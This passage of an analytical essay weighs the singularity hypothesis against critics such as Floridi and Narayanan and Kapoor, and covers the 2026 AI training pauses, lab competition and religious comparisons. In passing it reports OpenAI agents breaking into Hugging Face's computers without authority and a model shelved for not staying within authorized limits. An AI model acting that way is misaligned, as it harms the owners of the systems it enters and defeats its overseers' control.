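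Floridi thinks that believers in the singularity and people who deny that AI matters both overlook what machines do without being intelligent. A dishwasher cleans plates well because someone built a box in which its simple method works. He argues that people have similarly "enveloped" much of the world by filling it with devices and data that suit machines. He thinks the resulting changes are enormous, but that people made them and the danger is that people will misuse the results. The initials "H.A.L." in his title stand for "Humanity At Large". In the later article *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, he again rejects both the singularity and the denial that AI matters.

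The idea of an envelope explains route-finding and automatic landing better than it explains language models, which learned from text that people wrote for one another. Floridi also called any concern about superintelligence laughable, because nobody had any idea how to begin building it. He predicted that no program would win the gold medal in a well-known version of Turing's test by July 2018, and none did. But in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. This result makes Floridi's reason for ignoring superintelligence look much weaker, though it doesn't undermine his case for watching the people who use AI.

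### AI as normal technology

The most developed version of the institutional objection is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they think people can and should stay in control of it, and that it will take decades to transform the economy. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity.

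Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages. Invention produces methods, such as large language models. Application turns the methods into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. In diffusion, usually the slowest stage, people, organizations and laws adapt to the products. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* compare diffusion with the electrification of factories. The economist Paul David described in 1990 how owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around a separate motor for each machine.

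According to estimates in the slides, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If it saves a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating access as adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. AI use has changed a good deal since those figures were collected, but having a tool is still different from reorganizing work around it.

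They also replace intelligence with capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Power matters more, in their view, and a system doesn't get it simply by becoming more capable. Somebody has to give it access to bank accounts or laboratories, and institutions can refuse. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, regardless of his skill as a strategist.

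The distinction is useful, but a capable system may not need permission to act. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no authority over its computers and got in anyway. People may also give AI power willingly. A company that lets AI make decisions can act faster than one that checks each decision, so its competitors will feel pressure to do the same.

Other critics object to the word "normal". In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk tells Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate but less striking title.

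### A feedback loop inside a few laboratories

A defender of the intelligence explosion can accept all of this about diffusion, because Good's machines only have to design better machines. That work happens inside the companies that already own the machines, so it does not depend on adoption by hospitals or law firms. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a common belief that an explosion requires only a fully automated research pipeline.

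These companies adopt their own tools very quickly. In *The bottleneck migrates*, Pouladian quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. Two years earlier the share was negligible. Factory owners took decades to make a comparable change, but they had to rebuild their factories and did not make the motors themselves.

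Writing most of the code is still far from doing most of the research. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's view that current systems are far along in carrying out research but much less so in choosing which problems matter. A laboratory also depends on the outside world for chips, electricity and investment. According to *Lossy self-improvement*, two or perhaps three companies are becoming an oligopoly with access to the best models. So very few organizations have to change for the self-improvement loop to start, but a government would also have very few to regulate.

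Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no improvement in an AI system's own design can remove obstacles outside it, so recursive self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence. But in a note to the guide, they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeds. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan told a conference of AI researchers in Seoul that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity, though he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

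Given this concession, the framework offers good reasons to expect slow effects from a given level of AI, but it can't rule out a sudden change in that level. On the other hand, the singularity hypothesis predicts a break in human history as well as acceleration. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates faster progress in the models from the wider effects on society, and suggests that better models will remove fewer of the barriers to those effects than people assume. If a laboratory's models improved explosively while the rest of the world went on much as before, Good would have been right about the machines, but the singularity would not yet have happened.

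### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies stopped work that they could have continued. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, OpenAI stopped again and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* then reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

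The pauses show that AI does not develop purely by its own logic, but hardly any defender of the hypothesis believes it does. They are much weaker evidence against Vinge's claim about competition. A two-week pause is less than a sixth of the 89 days in which METR's time horizon doubles on the faster trend. The companies were also reacting to incidents that had already happened, so we learn little about whether they would stop because of a forecast.

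Competition was weakening AI companies' safety promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company decided it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

An invented example shows why a company might carry on despite the risk. Suppose that five laboratories each add two percentage points to the risk of a disaster, that each would count the disaster as a loss of 100, and that a laboratory loses 3 by pausing. A laboratory that pauses alone avoids an expected loss of 2 but loses 3, so it carries on. If all five pause, each avoids an expected loss of 10 and still loses only 3. All five would be better off pausing together, but none has a reason to go first. A fine of more than 1 for carrying on would lead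 every laboratory to pause, so the outcome depends on whether an institution can impose the fine.

No such institution existed in the United States by the autumn of 2026. In September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic could commit on its own only to the first. That month six technology executives signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had urged the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Vinge's claim would face a serious test if all the leading companies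 stopped, by law or by agreement, for long enough to lose money.

### Who sets the terms of debate

An October 2026 essay in the British magazine Prospect argues that the AI industry benefits when people think of technical progress as a law of nature. It starts with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher at Anthropic, who accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives. The essay laments that journalists hardly questioned his predictions and assumed that the people who build AI must know best. In it, the linguist Emily Bender complains that the news media treat insiders as experts, whether they promise miracles or catastrophe, and put everyone else in a "sceptics box". ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* adds that once people see AI as unstoppable, questions about cost and accountability start to sound like resistance to progress.

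Nordmann argued in 2008 that large technical projects combine so many fields that experts have to take one another's claims on trust. A biologist who would dispute an extravagant claim about biology may leave one about computer chips unchallenged. In this way, he wrote, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes".

These are good reasons to ask more people, including those who study institutions and labour, but they don't show that the insiders are wrong. Chalmers, Bostrom and Good made their arguments as academics, and Coxon's accusation did not make his employer look good.

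Prospect, Floridi and Nordmann also say that talk of superintelligence distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and legislatures with limited time for AI still have to choose which risks to discuss.

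### Comparisons with religion

Some critics go further and call the singularity a religious idea. They base the comparison on quite different things.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compares Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writers who expected the end of the world. Both groups feel trapped in a bad or limited world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to enter it in better bodies. The ancient writers relied on God to bring this about, while Kurzweil and Moravec rely on evolution and technology. Floridi sees a similar story of salvation, with good fighting evil and little time left.

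In *Software Immortals*, a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot focuses on the hope of surviving death as a computer program. The blog post *Future of AI 5* (2016) also likens the singularity to the promise of eternal life. It adds that accepting death is beneficial because having limited time gives people a reason to use it well. The comparison fits Kurzweil, who hopes to live indefinitely, but not Good's argument, which includes no promise of a longer life.

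In *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compare the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, since both are momentous events that nobody has seen and that are remote in time. They find that neither logical argument nor evidence supports belief in the singularity, and conclude that believers are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. They say that the singularity might still happen. This is the most serious of the religious comparisons, because it would apply even if the story had no heaven in it. But it is only as strong as the case against the arguments for the singularity. The estimates of research returns and the records of AI's share of research are disputed, but someone who changes her mind when they change is not relying on faith.

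In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven sets of ideas under one acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, followers of the first four look forward to technology that transforms people, minds and eventually the cosmos. Rationalists here are an online community that tries to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that its members use visions of paradise and extinction to justify dangerous projects. Both have compared it to a secular religion.

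The historical claim is partly true. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society, and several of the movements share people and donors. But the label covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to ban it. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine Asterisk, objected that Gebru and Torres treat separate philosophies as a single block. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked about being grouped with cosmists when he had never met one.

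### Where a belief comes from

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The resemblance was real, but in 1965 astronomers reported the radiation that a hot early universe would have left behind, and most physicists accepted that Lemaître had been broadly right. Similarly, scientists rightly still use the statistical idea of correlation, although Francis Galton, who introduced it, also coined the word "eugenics".

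The origin of the singularity hypothesis doesn't determine whether machines will improve themselves at an increasing rate. Eden has a point when he complains that words like "cultish" delegitimize the debate without answering anyone's arguments. Origins matter more when we are judging a movement's goals. If someone proposes to redesign human beings, it is reasonable to ask what happened when others tried.

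Motives matter when we have to take someone's word. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence is near. An executive who profits from the belief would say so 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false, so his word should raise your estimate only to 22 per cent. An equally well-informed person with nothing to gain might also say so 90 per cent of the time if it were true, but only 30 per cent if it were false. Her word should raise your estimate to 43 per cent. The same discount applies to a sceptic whose reputation depends on being right. But if any of them offers an argument or a measurement that others can check, their motives no longer matter.
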